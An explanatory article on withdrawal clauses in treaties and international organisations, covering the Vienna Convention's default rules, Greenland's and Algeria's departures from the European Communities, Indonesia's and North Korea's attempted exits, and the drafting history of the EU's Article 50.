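# Withdrawal clauses in unions and treaties, from Article 50 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Article X

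## What treaty withdrawal is and the rules that govern it

A state withdraws from a treaty or international organisation when it lawfully ends its own membership while the other members remain. It does not need their consent, though it usually has to give advance notice. Most modern treaties have a short withdrawal clause near the end that sets out whether a member may leave, when, and on what terms. The best-known are Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, under which the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, and Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which North Korea invoked in 1993 and again in 2003.

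States negotiating a withdrawal clause want their partners to keep promises that become burdensome, but they also want to be able to leave if the treaty turns out to be a mistake. People drafting agreements on artificial intelligence now face the same conflict. If negotiators do not settle the terms of withdrawal, the default rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Britain's foreign ministry reprints as FCDO (1980).

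### Withdrawal and its neighbours

Lawyers also call withdrawal "denunciation", an older word that *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) treats as a synonym. Withdrawal differs from termination, which ends a treaty for all its parties. In a treaty between two states, however, one state's withdrawal also ends the treaty. A treaty with more parties normally survives withdrawals, even if they leave it with fewer members than it needed to enter into force, unless its text sets a minimum number of parties. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, lapses if fewer than six parties remain.

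Suspension temporarily releases states from their obligations under a treaty. The states concerned remain parties, and Article 72 of the Vienna Convention bars them from doing anything that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Some treaties also contain an escape clause, which lets a single state pause certain duties during an emergency. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, classes it among the tools states use while they remain members. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or alter a particular provision for itself, whereas withdrawal normally takes a state out of the whole treaty.

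Expulsion is the reverse of withdrawal because the other members remove a state against its will. Secession occurs when a region breaks away from the state it belongs to. A withdrawal clause gives rights only to member states, not to their regions. Greenland's departure from the European Communities in 1985 is therefore hard to classify as either withdrawal or secession, since Greenland was not itself a member state and stayed within the Danish realm.

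Helfer (2005) complained in *Exiting Treaties* that many observers confuse withdrawal with breach. A state that withdraws has to announce it, while a state that breaks a treaty often does so quietly and hopes nobody will notice. Withdrawal is also lawful, so the other members cannot bring the departing state before the treaty's own tribunal for ceasing to comply after its exit, and they gain no right to stop complying in return. They can try to deny it the treaty's benefits, which is easy with a trade preference but not with a stable climate. The legal difference depends on procedure. A state that ignores the conditions in the withdrawal clause remains a party, and may well be in breach if it stops complying.

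### The parts of a withdrawal clause

Many clauses set an initial period after the treaty takes effect during which no state may give notice of withdrawal. In the Paris Agreement on climate change, this period is three years, followed by a notice period of twelve months. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) traces how these rules delayed the first American exit. President Trump announced it on 1 June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and the United States was outside the agreement for just 107 days. When the United States gave notice again in January 2025, the initial period had passed, so only the twelve-month notice period applied.

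Other treaties have no initial period. A member may leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. Stricter treaties allow withdrawal only at intervals. This is common in bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Of 2,519 such treaties, Huikuri and Shim found that 78 (3 per cent) allow exit at any time, 1,235 (49 per cent) allow it at any time after an initial term, and 884 (35 per cent) allow it only within a set window and renew automatically if neither state uses it. A government that misses the twelve-month window in the 2008 treaty between Oman and the Belgium–Luxembourg union is bound for another 20 years.

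A clause may also limit the permitted reasons for withdrawal. Most do not, and the typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives a date and no explanation. Arms control is the main exception. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let either side leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and required it to say what the events were. The NPT's Article X has similar wording. These are called stated-reasons clauses, and they are generally self-judging, meaning that the leaving state alone decides whether it has met the condition. A treaty may also make withdrawal easier after a particular event. *Insuring the weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) points out that under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a state on the losing side over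 an amendment can leave immediately, whereas an ordinary withdrawal takes a year.

The notice period runs from a state's announcement that it is leaving to its release from the treaty. It is usually six or twelve months, although the International Labour Organization requires two years. The four Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims set a one-year period, but if the departing state is at war, its notice has no effect until peace has come and the protected people have gone home. During the notice period, the departing state remains bound by all its obligations, and it stays responsible afterwards for any breach it commits in that time. The period also gives the other members time to protect themselves once they know that a state is leaving.

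A withdrawing state usually sends its notice to the depositary, which is the state, organisation or official that keeps the original text and passes messages between the parties. Under Article 78 of the Vienna Convention, a notice counts as made once the depositary receives it, but each of the other states counts as having received it only when the depositary has informed that state. Treaties can require notice to additional recipients. The NPT, for example, requires notice to the UN Security Council as well as to the other parties.

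Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. Gambia and South Africa both did so after announcing that they would leave the International Criminal Court (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). Article 50 of the EU treaty has no express provision on revocation, and lawyers disagreed over whether Britain could revoke its notice.

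Last come surviving obligations, the duties that still bind a state after it has left. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea these are the financial and contractual obligations it built up as a member. A state that leaves the International Criminal Court does not thereby escape cases already under way. Investment treaties go furthest, with clauses that commonly protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years; the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers investment in energy, does so for twenty. (Investment lawyers often call these "sunset clauses", a name that in most other fields means an expiry date.)

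Huikuri and Shim measure how long a treaty commits a state by adding its initial term, notice period and survival period. Under a treaty with a ten-year initial term, a year's notice and fifteen years' survival, a state that wanted to leave the day after ratifying would still have some obligations for 26 years. Across the treaties they study, the total ranges from six months to 51 years. The method slightly overstates the commitment for some treaties. In the 2012 treaty between Gabon and Turkey, for example, the year's notice can run inside the ten-year initial term, so the sum counts that year twice. Even so, the range is very wide for treaties that all do much the same job.

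### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) came into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It governs treaties between states, and most of its rules on withdrawal apply only where the treaty in question has no different provision.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty in conformity with the treaty's own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent. A state can therefore leave with the other parties' consent even if the treaty forbids it to withdraw unilaterally.

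Under Article 56, if a treaty has no provision on termination, denunciation or withdrawal, the presumption is that no state may leave unilaterally. A state can rebut this by showing that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

Helfer traces how the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, arrived at this compromise wording. Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the Commission in 1957, assumed that a treaty that did not mention withdrawal would last indefinitely and end only by common agreement, with exceptions for treaties such as alliances and commercial agreements. Humphrey Waldock, reporting in 1963, preferred to sort treaties by type. States could leave trade treaties, alliances and the founding treaties of international organisations, while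 boundary, peace and disarmament treaties would stay in force indefinitely. The Commission could not agree on which treaties belonged in each group, so the final text refers only to the parties' intention and the treaty's nature, both of which states can dispute.

In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises the covenant, concluded that it could not, on reasoning similar to Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Committee argued that the omission was deliberate, because the covenant's optional protocol does have a withdrawal clause, and that the rights belong to a country's people and survive a change of government. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result through Article 54, under which North Korea could leave only if every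 other party agreed, and Denmark, for one, did not. North Korea submitted its overdue report to the Committee in 2000 and appears to have accepted that it was still a party.

States have been less compliant when an organisation's founding treaty has no withdrawal clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All of them returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation, often paying some of the dues for the years they missed. Several scholars take this as proof that customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, forbids leaving such organisations. Helfer concludes instead that forbidding withdrawal may be a poor way to secure cooperation. On either reading, the rule did not stop these states from leaving, but it did shape the terms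 on which they returned.

The Convention also allows exits that a treaty does not provide for, but only on narrow grounds. Article 60 covers material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may respond by terminating or suspending the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties may, if they are unanimous, end it for everyone or only between themselves and the offender. The second option comes close to expulsion. An injured state acting alone may suspend the treaty if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every party's position, but Article 60 gives it no right to withdraw. Provisions that protect people, such as bans on reprisals in humanitarian treaties, stay in force despite a breach.

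Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use this argument against a boundary treaty, or when its own breach caused the change. International lawyers read these conditions strictly, and a government that merely regrets a treaty will not meet them.

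Articles 65 to 68 set the procedure. A state relying on one of the Convention's grounds must tell the other parties in writing what it proposes to do and why, and then normally wait at least three months. It may go ahead unless another party objects, in which case the parties must look for a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General. A state using an ordinary withdrawal clause instead has to give only the explanation, if any, that the clause requires.

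Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from any further duty to perform the treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Rights and obligations that arose from carrying out the treaty before that date remain. Article 43 also preserves duties that bind the state independently of the treaty under customary law.

### How common the clauses are

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. An earlier survey by Kelvin Widdows of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 had put the share at nearly 90 per cent. Helfer suspects that the many bilateral treaties in the newer sample affected its results, but Widdows counted bilateral treaties too, so this explains the gap only if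 they made up a smaller share of the earlier survey. A treaty without an exit clause may still expire. In a separate random sample of 146 treaties, two-thirds had a limited duration.

The share is similar for international organisations. Daßler and colleagues found a withdrawal clause in 146 of 264 founding treaties from 1944 to 2014, or 55 per cent. The clause appeared in 41 per cent of treaties that gave each member a veto and 77 per cent of those that gave some votes more weight than others. Daßler and colleagues do not call this link causal, but it fits their argument that states which expect to be outvoted ask for a withdrawal clause before they join.

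Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties that face an enforcement problem, where each member gains by cheating while the rest comply, and longer initial periods in treaties that face a commitment problem, where a government may later be tempted to go back on its word. Few environmental treaties have long notice periods, even though they face an enforcement problem, since a country benefits from cleaner air or fuller seas whether or not it pays for them. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 such treaties from 1994 to 2014. Only about 2 per cent required more than twelve months' notice, about 34 per cent required exactly twelve, just over a quarter required less, and some 36 per cent stated no notice period. The same study found that states are more likely to sign a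 treaty whose notice period matches those they have accepted before, so habit may explain much of this pattern. Twelve months is also the Vienna Convention's default.

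## Leaving without a clause, from Greenland's departure to the debate before Lisbon

The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which set up the European Economic Community (EEC), had rules for admitting new members but none for members that wanted to leave. There was no withdrawal clause until Article 50 took effect with the Treaty of Lisbon in 2009. Before then, Britain held a referendum on membership, and two territories, Algeria and Greenland, left. No member state left, so the courts never had to decide whether one could.

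### Two readings of an "unlimited period"

Under Article 240, the Treaty of Rome was "concluded for an unlimited period". The earlier coal and steel treaty of 1951 had a term of 50 years. A treaty with an unlimited term does not expire, but lawyers disagreed over whether such a term also bars members from leaving.

The law professor Joseph Weiler argued from the text that Article 240, the Treaty of Rome's clause on duration, bans withdrawal. His *Alternatives to Withdrawal from an International Organization* (1986), a shortened version of an article from the year before, starts from the rule that a treaty normally lasts indefinitely unless it sets an end date. The drafters could therefore have made the Community permanent by leaving duration out, so if Article 240 adds anything, it must be a ban on withdrawal. One objection is that the drafters may only have wanted to mark the contrast with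 the 50-year coal and steel treaty. They had also passed over a stronger word, "indissoluble", which appeared in the draft treaty for the failed European Political Community. Weiler knew this but gave it little weight, because the negotiating records of the Treaty of Rome had not been published.

A footnote in the original 1985 article mentions the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, whose founding treaty has unlimited duration and includes a right to withdraw. Weiler thought this could support his reading, since states that want both can write both into a treaty. But it also shows that unlimited duration does not by itself rule out withdrawal.

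The Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, leaned towards the strict reading. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), a dispute over an Italian electricity bill, it held that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and accepted a "permanent limitation" of their sovereign rights, so a later national law could not override Community law. In a 1971 case against France, it added that states could not take back powers they had given to the Community unless the treaty expressly allowed it. Both cases concerned the obligations of member states, not withdrawal, so a state could accept both rulings and still maintain that it was free to leave.

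Others argued that sovereignty preserved a right to leave. Hillion (2016) sets out their case in *Leaving the European Union, the Union way*. They held that the founding treaties, however unusual, were still treaties between states, so general international law applied where they were silent on withdrawal. That helps a departing state less than it might seem, because the default rule in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention is itself weighted against leaving. Pleading a fundamental change of circumstances would also have been difficult. Every member had signed up to an "ever closer union", and every major treaty change needed its agreement, so it could hardly claim that integration was unforeseen.

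The German Constitutional Court had a better argument, based on national law. In October 1993 it reviewed Germany's ratification of the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. It allowed the ratification, but held that European law applied in Germany only because the German parliament had consented to it. The court said the member states were still the "masters of the treaties". Germany had joined for an unlimited period and intended to stay for the long term, but could ultimately revoke its membership by a contrary act. This settled the question for German institutions, but not for the Court of Justice or the other members, who might still have treated a German departure as a breach.

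The two sides disagreed only about leaving unilaterally. Athanassiou (2009), in *Withdrawal and Expulsion from the EU and EMU*, a legal paper for the European Central Bank, concluded that a negotiated withdrawal would have been legally possible even before Lisbon. Weiler doubted that the legal answer mattered much in practice. He predicted that the other members would be unlikely to use the law to stop a state that had decided to leave. He also predicted that the state would not leave abruptly, because Community law reached so far into ordinary business that leaving without negotiation would damage its economy.

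Weiler worried more about states that stayed and evaded their obligations. France boycotted Community meetings in the mid-1960s until its partners in effect conceded a national veto over vital interests. Britain later blocked common rules on fish conservation in the Council, where the governments meet, and then cited their absence as its reason for imposing its own. A member could also disregard the laws it disliked. A ban on leaving does not prevent these tactics, and it may encourage them if it keeps an unwilling state inside.

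### Britain's referendum of 1975

In June 1975 the British government asked voters whether the country should stay in the European Community, which it had joined two and a half years earlier. About two-thirds voted to stay. Hillion takes the question to imply that nobody, at least in Britain, doubted that a member state could leave. The vote is good evidence of what British politicians assumed but weak evidence of the law, because the government never had to send a notice of withdrawal and the other members never had to answer one.

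In 1981 the Labour Party, by then in opposition, proposed to take Britain out of the Community without a second referendum, relying on general international law. The Greek socialist party PASOK had similar plans. The lack of an exit clause did not stop either party from planning to leave. Labour lost the next election, and PASOK changed its mind once in government and kept Greece in the Community.

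### How Greenland left

Greenland was a Danish colony from 1721 until 1953, when it became part of the Danish kingdom proper. In Denmark's 1972 referendum on joining the Community, 70 per cent of Greenlanders voted against. The country as a whole voted in favour, so Greenland had to join in January 1973. The Faroe Islands, another Danish possession, already had home rule and stayed out.

This difference encouraged Greenlanders to seek home rule. In July 1975 a Danish minister told the Council that if Greenland gained home rule and a majority there wanted to change its relationship with the EEC, Denmark would not block it. Greenlanders approved home rule in January 1979, again by 70 per cent, and it began on 1 May. A party opposed to Community membership won the first elections to the new assembly. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of debates in the British Parliament, Greenlanders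 wanted control of their fisheries, which supplied half their exports, and saw leaving the Community as the next step after home rule. One MP added that Greenlanders resented German trawlers for breaking the fishing rules.

On 23 February 1982 Greenland held a consultative referendum, in which 52 per cent voted to leave and 46.1 per cent to stay. Greenland could not act on the result itself, because Denmark still handled its foreign affairs. In May the Danish government sent the Council a memorandum, which the European Commission's *Status of Greenland* (1983) reprints. Denmark proposed to amend the founding treaties under their ordinary revision procedures, which for the EEC meant Article 236, rather than give notice of withdrawal. The draft added the sentence "This Treaty shall not apply to Greenland" to each of the three treaties. Under Article 236, the Council first had to consult the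 Parliament and the Commission and give a favourable opinion. A conference of all the governments then had to agree on the amendments, and every member state had to ratify them.

Denmark also asked for Greenland to become one of the "overseas countries and territories", a status the Treaty of Rome had created for the colonies and former colonies of member states. The status gave them trade preferences and aid without the duties of membership. The Commission regretted the request but supported it, on the main condition that Greenland could sell its fish in the Community duty-free only as long as the Community was satisfied with its own access to Greenland's waters.

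Fishing then took up most of a year's negotiations. Under the final agreement, the Community kept roughly its existing quotas in Greenland's waters and paid 26.5 million ECU (the Community's unit of account) a year for them, up from 18.5 million in an earlier draft. The annual payment was worth about £15 million, or some £330 for each of Greenland's 45,000 people. The agreement ran for ten years and could then be renewed for six years at a time. The European Commission (2002) later described the agreement as "intrinsically linked" to Greenland's departure.

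Whether Greenland did well is debatable. In 1983 the European Parliament's political affairs committee predicted that Greenland would almost certainly be worse off commercially outside the Community. When the House of Commons debated the deal in July 1984, the Labour spokesman George Foulkes thought the Greenlanders had out-negotiated everybody, including Britain. The Conservative MP Teddy Taylor replied that the fish they were giving up were worth about 60 million ECU a year, more than twice the payment. His comparison left out the value of duty-free sales, which the minister said would depend on how much Greenland exported. Either way, Greenland obtained money and market access that no treaty had guaranteed to a departing territory. It could do so because the members, above all West Germany, wanted to keep using its fishing grounds.

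The governments signed the amending treaty on 13 March 1984 and aimed for Greenland to leave on 1 January 1985, but not all of them had ratified it by then. France ratified on 12 January and West Germany and Ireland on 24 January, according to the record of the *Treaty amending, with regard to Greenland, the Treaties establishing the European Communities* (1984) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The treaty came into force on 1 February 1985, almost three years after the referendum, and the Community lost about half its land area.

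### Why Greenland and Algeria were weak precedents

Greenland's exit needed the consent of all ten member states, and any of them could have blocked or delayed it by failing to ratify. It therefore fitted the undisputed rule that the parties to a treaty can change it as they please if they all agree. It set no precedent for a government claiming a right to leave against the others' wishes. The Community also did not lose a member, since Denmark stayed in and its membership covered less territory.

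The institutions took care to keep the precedent narrow. *Rapport de la commission des affaires juridiques du Parlement européen* (1983), by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, called the Danish route legally beyond reproach and so declined to consider whether a unilateral notice would have been valid. It pointed out that a European island such as Texel, off the Dutch coast, could never follow Greenland into overseas-territory status, because that status was open only to places outside Europe. The Commission saw the same advantage in using an existing category with a fixed entry condition, since a special status invented for Greenland could have become a model for any other territory.

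Algeria had left with far less formality. When the Treaty of Rome was signed, France governed Algeria as part of its own territory, and Article 227 of the treaty named it among the places where much of Community law applied. Algeria stopped being part of a member state when it became independent in 1962. Nobody amended the treaty, and Article 227 still mentioned Algeria when the legal affairs committee wrote its report 21 years later. The committee concluded only that the Community had accepted, in fact and in law, the departure of a territory outside Europe. Even that overstates how far Algeria chose to leave the Community, because Algerians had voted to leave France and lost Community membership as a result. Greenland stayed with Denmark, so Denmark had to ask the other members to change the treaty.

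Governments improvised in both cases. For Algeria they left the legal text out of date, and for Greenland they turned an amendment procedure into an exit procedure. Taylor asked in the 1984 debate whether the Community should now write clear rules for departing members, instead of treating them as if they were in prison. Ray Whitney, the junior foreign minister, thought this would waste negotiating effort, since no member state intended to leave.

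### Indonesia and the United Nations

The League of Nations let members leave on two years' notice. The drafters of the UN Charter left out such a clause in 1945, without agreeing on what its absence meant. Schwelb (1967), in *Withdrawal from the United Nations*, shows that governments were inconsistent. Britain thought the Charter implied a power to leave, and the Soviet Union saw that power as part of sovereignty. Yet a drafting subcommittee that included a Soviet delegate had unanimously opposed any right to withdraw. The founding conference settled on a declaration outside the Charter, accepting that the UN would not compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to leave. Scholars then disagreed about the declaration's legal force.

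In January 1965 Indonesia announced its withdrawal from the UN in protest at Malaysia's election to the Security Council. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, consulted the members, but neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly took a formal decision. On 26 February he replied that he had noted Indonesia's statement and hoped the country would return. On 1 March his staff removed its flag and nameplate. The UN stopped listing Indonesia as a member, and in December the Assembly left it out when setting members' contributions for 1965 to 1967.

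In September 1966, after a change of leadership, Indonesia sent a telegram saying that it would "resume full co-operation". Three days later, the United Nations legal office observed in a memorandum that Indonesia now seemed to regard its absence as a pause in cooperation rather than a withdrawal, and that nothing the UN had done ruled this out. The Assembly went along with this, and on 28 September its president invited the Indonesian delegates to take their seats.

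The lack of a withdrawal clause had not kept Indonesia in the UN, and for about nineteen months it was unclear whether the country was still a member. This uncertainty later made it easier for Indonesia to return. A clear withdrawal clause would have made the departure more orderly, but Indonesia would then have had to apply for membership again, and any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the application.

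### North Korea and the covenant on civil rights

North Korea's attempt to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights met much firmer resistance. On 21 August 1997 a UN expert body, the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, criticised the country's human rights record and asked it to submit a report that it had owed the Human Rights Committee for almost ten years. Two days later North Korea wrote that it was withdrawing from the covenant. It called the withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rule on withdrawal could restrict, and said it had no complaint about the covenant itself.

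The United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997) reprints the letter and the reply of the UN's lawyers. North Korea was not a party to the Vienna Convention, and the covenant predated it, but the lawyers argued that the convention's rules on withdrawal also reflected customary law. They rejected every possible ground for withdrawal except the consent of all the other parties. A fundamental change of circumstances did not apply, they said, because the resolution criticizing North Korea came from a body separate from the covenant.

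The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 26 (61)*, adopted in October 1997, is shorter and stricter. The Committee argues that the drafters left out a withdrawal clause on purpose and that the covenant is not the kind of temporary treaty that implies a right to leave. It concludes that international law does not permit a party to withdraw, and it does not mention withdrawal by unanimous consent.

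The claim that the omission was deliberate is weakened by its entire reliance on comparison with related treaties, since the UN's lawyers found no sign that the drafters had ever discussed withdrawal. It is still stronger than the equivalent argument about the Treaty of Rome, which Weiler had to base on a phrase about duration. The same negotiators wrote the covenant and its protocol at the same time and put a withdrawal clause only in the protocol.

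North Korea submitted a report in 2000, but its later conduct is harder to interpret. According to *Scrutinizing North Korea’s Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021), an article on 38 North, a website that follows the country, North Korea never formally revoked its notice of withdrawal, and it stopped dealing with the Committee after 2002. Its next report had been overdue since January 2004. 38 North concluded that North Korea in effect no longer considered itself a party. The Committee had kept North Korea legally bound, so other states could still hold it to the covenant, but had not secured its participation. This resembles the situation Weiler had described in the EEC, where a state remains a member but ignores the obligations it dislikes.

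The missing clause does seem to have deterred the Netherlands. Evatt (1998), in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, recalls that the Dutch government considered leaving the covenant after two Committee decisions in 1987 that would have required considerable changes to its social security laws. Its legal advisers told it that withdrawal was not possible, and it dropped the idea.

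## How Article 50 was written and how it works

In December 2001 the EU's leaders set up a Convention on the Future of Europe, which drafted a constitution. The Union expected to admit ten new members in 2004, most of them formerly communist, and hostility to the EU was growing in several existing member states. The Convention had 105 members from national governments and parliaments, the European Parliament and the Commission, and 13 candidate states took part. A steering group called the Praesidium wrote the drafts. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president, chaired it, and the British diplomat John Kerr ran its secretariat. The Convention wanted to bind the member states more closely, yet it wrote the EU's first withdrawal clause. Many of the clause's supporters strongly favoured integration and thought the clause would help the Union.

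### The first proposals

*A very European way out* (Ganderson, Donati and colleagues, 2024) traces the clause to a handful of papers that delegates submitted in September and October 2002. Andrew Duff, a federalist and British Liberal Democrat in the European Parliament, proposed letting members leave on terms agreed with the Union. The *Daily Telegraph* preferred exit without such rules, and Duff replied that leaving that way would guarantee "maximum disruption for everyone concerned". He also expected the departure of unwilling members to make the Union more stable and perhaps let the rest move ahead.

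Alain Lamassoure, a French centre-right member of the same parliament, wanted "strict and deterrent conditions" for leaving, but he thought a right to leave would weaken the charge that the EU was becoming a superstate. The French Socialist Robert Badinter wanted the Court of Justice to arbitrate. Elmar Brok, a German Christian Democrat, left withdrawal out of his own draft constitution because he thought it would undermine solidarity between members. He argued that if the Convention did include a right to withdraw, it should also consider a power to expel members.

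Peter Hain, the British government's representative, took the opposite position from Lamassoure. Under his draft of October 2002, a member state needed no "permission" to leave. Later that month Giscard included a withdrawal clause, still without details, in his outline of the constitution. He said soon afterwards that the EU would "never be a prison", but that a departing country would have to face a fair assessment of its terms. In 2019 he recalled that he had been responding to American newspapers that called the EU a prison.

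The Commission produced its own draft constitution, code-named Penelope, in December 2002. It allowed withdrawal only when the members were revising the constitution, and only after two years. A government that disliked a new treaty could then leave instead of vetoing it.

### The draft of April 2003 and the debate

The Praesidium published the full text of the withdrawal clause on 2 April 2003, in the European Convention's *Titre X : L'appartenance à l'Union* (2003). Under this version, then numbered Article 46, any member could leave, and the Union would negotiate an agreement with it. If they reached no agreement, membership would end two years after notice. The Praesidium explained that requiring an agreement would have made voluntary withdrawal meaningless. It left two matters for further study: the legal consequences of leaving without an agreement, and how the Council should vote on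 one. The draft required only a qualified majority, a set share of the governments well above half, whereas the Praesidium thought the treaties then in force would probably have required unanimity.

The Commission objected strongly. A senior official told the newspaper European Voice that governments could threaten to leave "as a blackmail against their fellows" and so extract concessions (Spinant 2003). Commissioners also feared that a member might quit and keep the economic benefits through the European Economic Area, which extends the single market to some non-members. The Irish and Danish governments, which had each lost a referendum on an EU treaty, worried that the clause would encourage campaigns to leave. Michel Barnier, a Commissioner who sat on the Praesidium, suggested, as a compromise, letting a state leave only if it refused to accept a change to the constitution.

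The Convention debated the draft on 25 April. EUobserver described members as split over whether the clause would appease Eurosceptics or help their cause. Gijs de Vries, for the Dutch government, argued that a right to leave at any time belonged in something like the International Postal Union, whereas the EU was a political union of peoples. *Suggestion for amendment of Article 46*, by the German parliamentarian Jürgen Meyer, proposed deleting the article. Meyer reasoned that in practice nobody could force a state to stay, so writing the right down would only help opponents of the EU to misuse it.

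Delegates from the Baltic states had a different concern, because their countries had regained independence from the Soviet Union only twelve years earlier. *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* (Huysmans, 2018) reports that Henrik Hololei, the Estonian government's representative, warned that without the article he would find it very difficult to defend the constitution at home. Frans Timmermans, from the Dutch parliament, sympathised but wanted three conditions: a state could leave only when the next treaty came up, would have to use the same procedure by which it had joined, and would need an agreement acceptable to both sides.

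The Praesidium rejected all three. Its revised text of 26 May, in European Convention (2003), kept the unilateral right. Many people believed that members could already leave without a clause, so the Praesidium thought it could not make exit depend on an agreement, though it did not settle whether that belief was correct. It said a written clause would clarify the position, provide a procedure and send "an important political signal" to anyone who considered the Union impossible to leave.

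The revision changed the procedure in three main ways. The departing state would now notify the European Council, the body of national leaders, which would set guidelines for the talks. The leaders could extend the two-year period if the departing state agreed, and the Praesidium hoped this would encourage a settlement. A former member that wanted to rejoin would have to apply like any other country.

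Most other amendments failed. Twenty signatories, including the French and Belgian governments, wanted to tie exit to treaty change. Lamassoure proposed a 20-year ban on rejoining. Two Eurosceptics, David Heathcoat-Amory from Britain and Jens-Peter Bonde from Denmark, wanted to cut the two-year period to one year and let the departing state attend the other members' talks about its exit terms.

National leaders signed the constitution in October 2004, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, for reasons that had little to do with the withdrawal clause. When governments reused much of the text in 2007, Kerr pressed them to keep the clause. They put it in the Lisbon Treaty almost unchanged, and it took effect as Article 50 on 1 December 2009.

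### Kerr's account

On the day Britain gave notice in March 2017, The Independent's *Article 50 was designed for European dictators, not the UK* reported Kerr's recollection that he had dictators in mind. When the clause was drafted, EU leaders feared that Jörg Haider, of Austria's far-right Freedom Party, might come to lead his country, and they were making it easier to suspend a member that abandoned the Union's values. Kerr expected that a dictatorship suspended in this way would probably want to walk out "in high dudgeon", and that an agreed procedure would limit the legal chaos. He told LBC's *Brexit* (2019) that the drafters never imagined a stable Western democracy using the clause.

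Kerr gave this account about fourteen years after the event, and the Praesidium's published comments contain nothing about dictators. His account does fit the layout of the draft, in which the article on suspending a member's rights came immediately before the one on withdrawal. Kerr also said he wanted to disprove British Eurosceptics' claim that members could not leave, a motive that matches the record better, though he thought a state could always leave simply by not paying or turning up.

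Kerr's claim to have invented the mechanism is disputed. A former adviser to the Belgian delegation, writing for the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, credits the British government's draft, which Hain presented as an independent initiative. Duff's and Lamassoure's papers predate Hain's by about six weeks. Under the final article, the departing state needs no permission, as Hain wanted, and the Union runs the negotiations, which is closer to Duff's plan.

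### Who wanted a right to leave

Huysmans's *Enlargement and exit* (2019) attributes the clause to the arrival of states that expected to be outvoted. The EU had been replacing national vetoes with majority voting since 1986. The ten countries joining in 2004 had an average income of 8,571 euros per head, compared with 29,124 in the existing fifteen, and had reason to fear cuts to farm payments and regional aid. Even voting together, the eight eastern European newcomers would have only 33 of the 124 votes in the Council, four short of blocking a decision.

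A veto would have protected the newcomers, but it would also have let each of them block any change it disliked. A member can credibly threaten to leave only once membership has become worse for it than being outside, so in Huysmans's view the older members gave up less by offering a right to leave.

To test this, he coded the amendments and speeches of 94 delegates as for or against a "free" right to leave. He counted delegates as against if they wanted to delete the clause or attach conditions to it, such as a compulsory agreement. A second coder reached the same result on 69 of the 75 texts. Only about a third of the delegates favoured free exit.

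Huysmans then ranked the future members by income per head and counted votes from each end until he reached the 88 needed for a qualified majority. The counts stopped at Portugal, with 13,994 euros, and Belgium, with 27,293, which mark the ends of what he calls the gridlock interval. Majorities can move policy into this range but not out of it, so countries outside it have the most to fear from being outvoted. Nine of the ten newcomers fell below the range, and a richer group that included Britain and Denmark lay above it. In a regression that controls for country size, a Soviet past and each party's hostility to the EU, delegates from the poorer countries were 54 percentage points more likely to favour free exit than delegates from countries inside the range, and those from the richer countries were 46 points more likely.

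These effects are large, but they come from the half of the delegates who took a recorded position, and delegates with strong views were probably more likely to take one. They also explain more about who wanted free exit than about why the Convention adopted it. A separate expert survey that Huysmans cites found that only 8 of 25 governments favoured an unconditional right to withdraw.

Ganderson and colleagues argue that Huysmans's single for-or-against measure obscures the decisive question. They coded 190 interventions by 123 delegates on whether a clause should exist and whether its terms should favour the departing state or the Union. Roughly four in five interventions accepted some kind of clause. Of those that addressed the terms, 86 per cent favoured the Union. In this account, integrationists accepted a right to leave because they could control how a state would use it.

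The researchers disagree most about the candidate countries' role. Huysmans says they demanded free exit as a condition of joining. Ganderson and colleagues find that nine delegates from formerly communist candidates wanted no clause, and that most of the others wanted terms favouring the Union. They also note that British, French and German politicians put the idea on the agenda, and that Giscard, who came from a founding member state, decided to include it.

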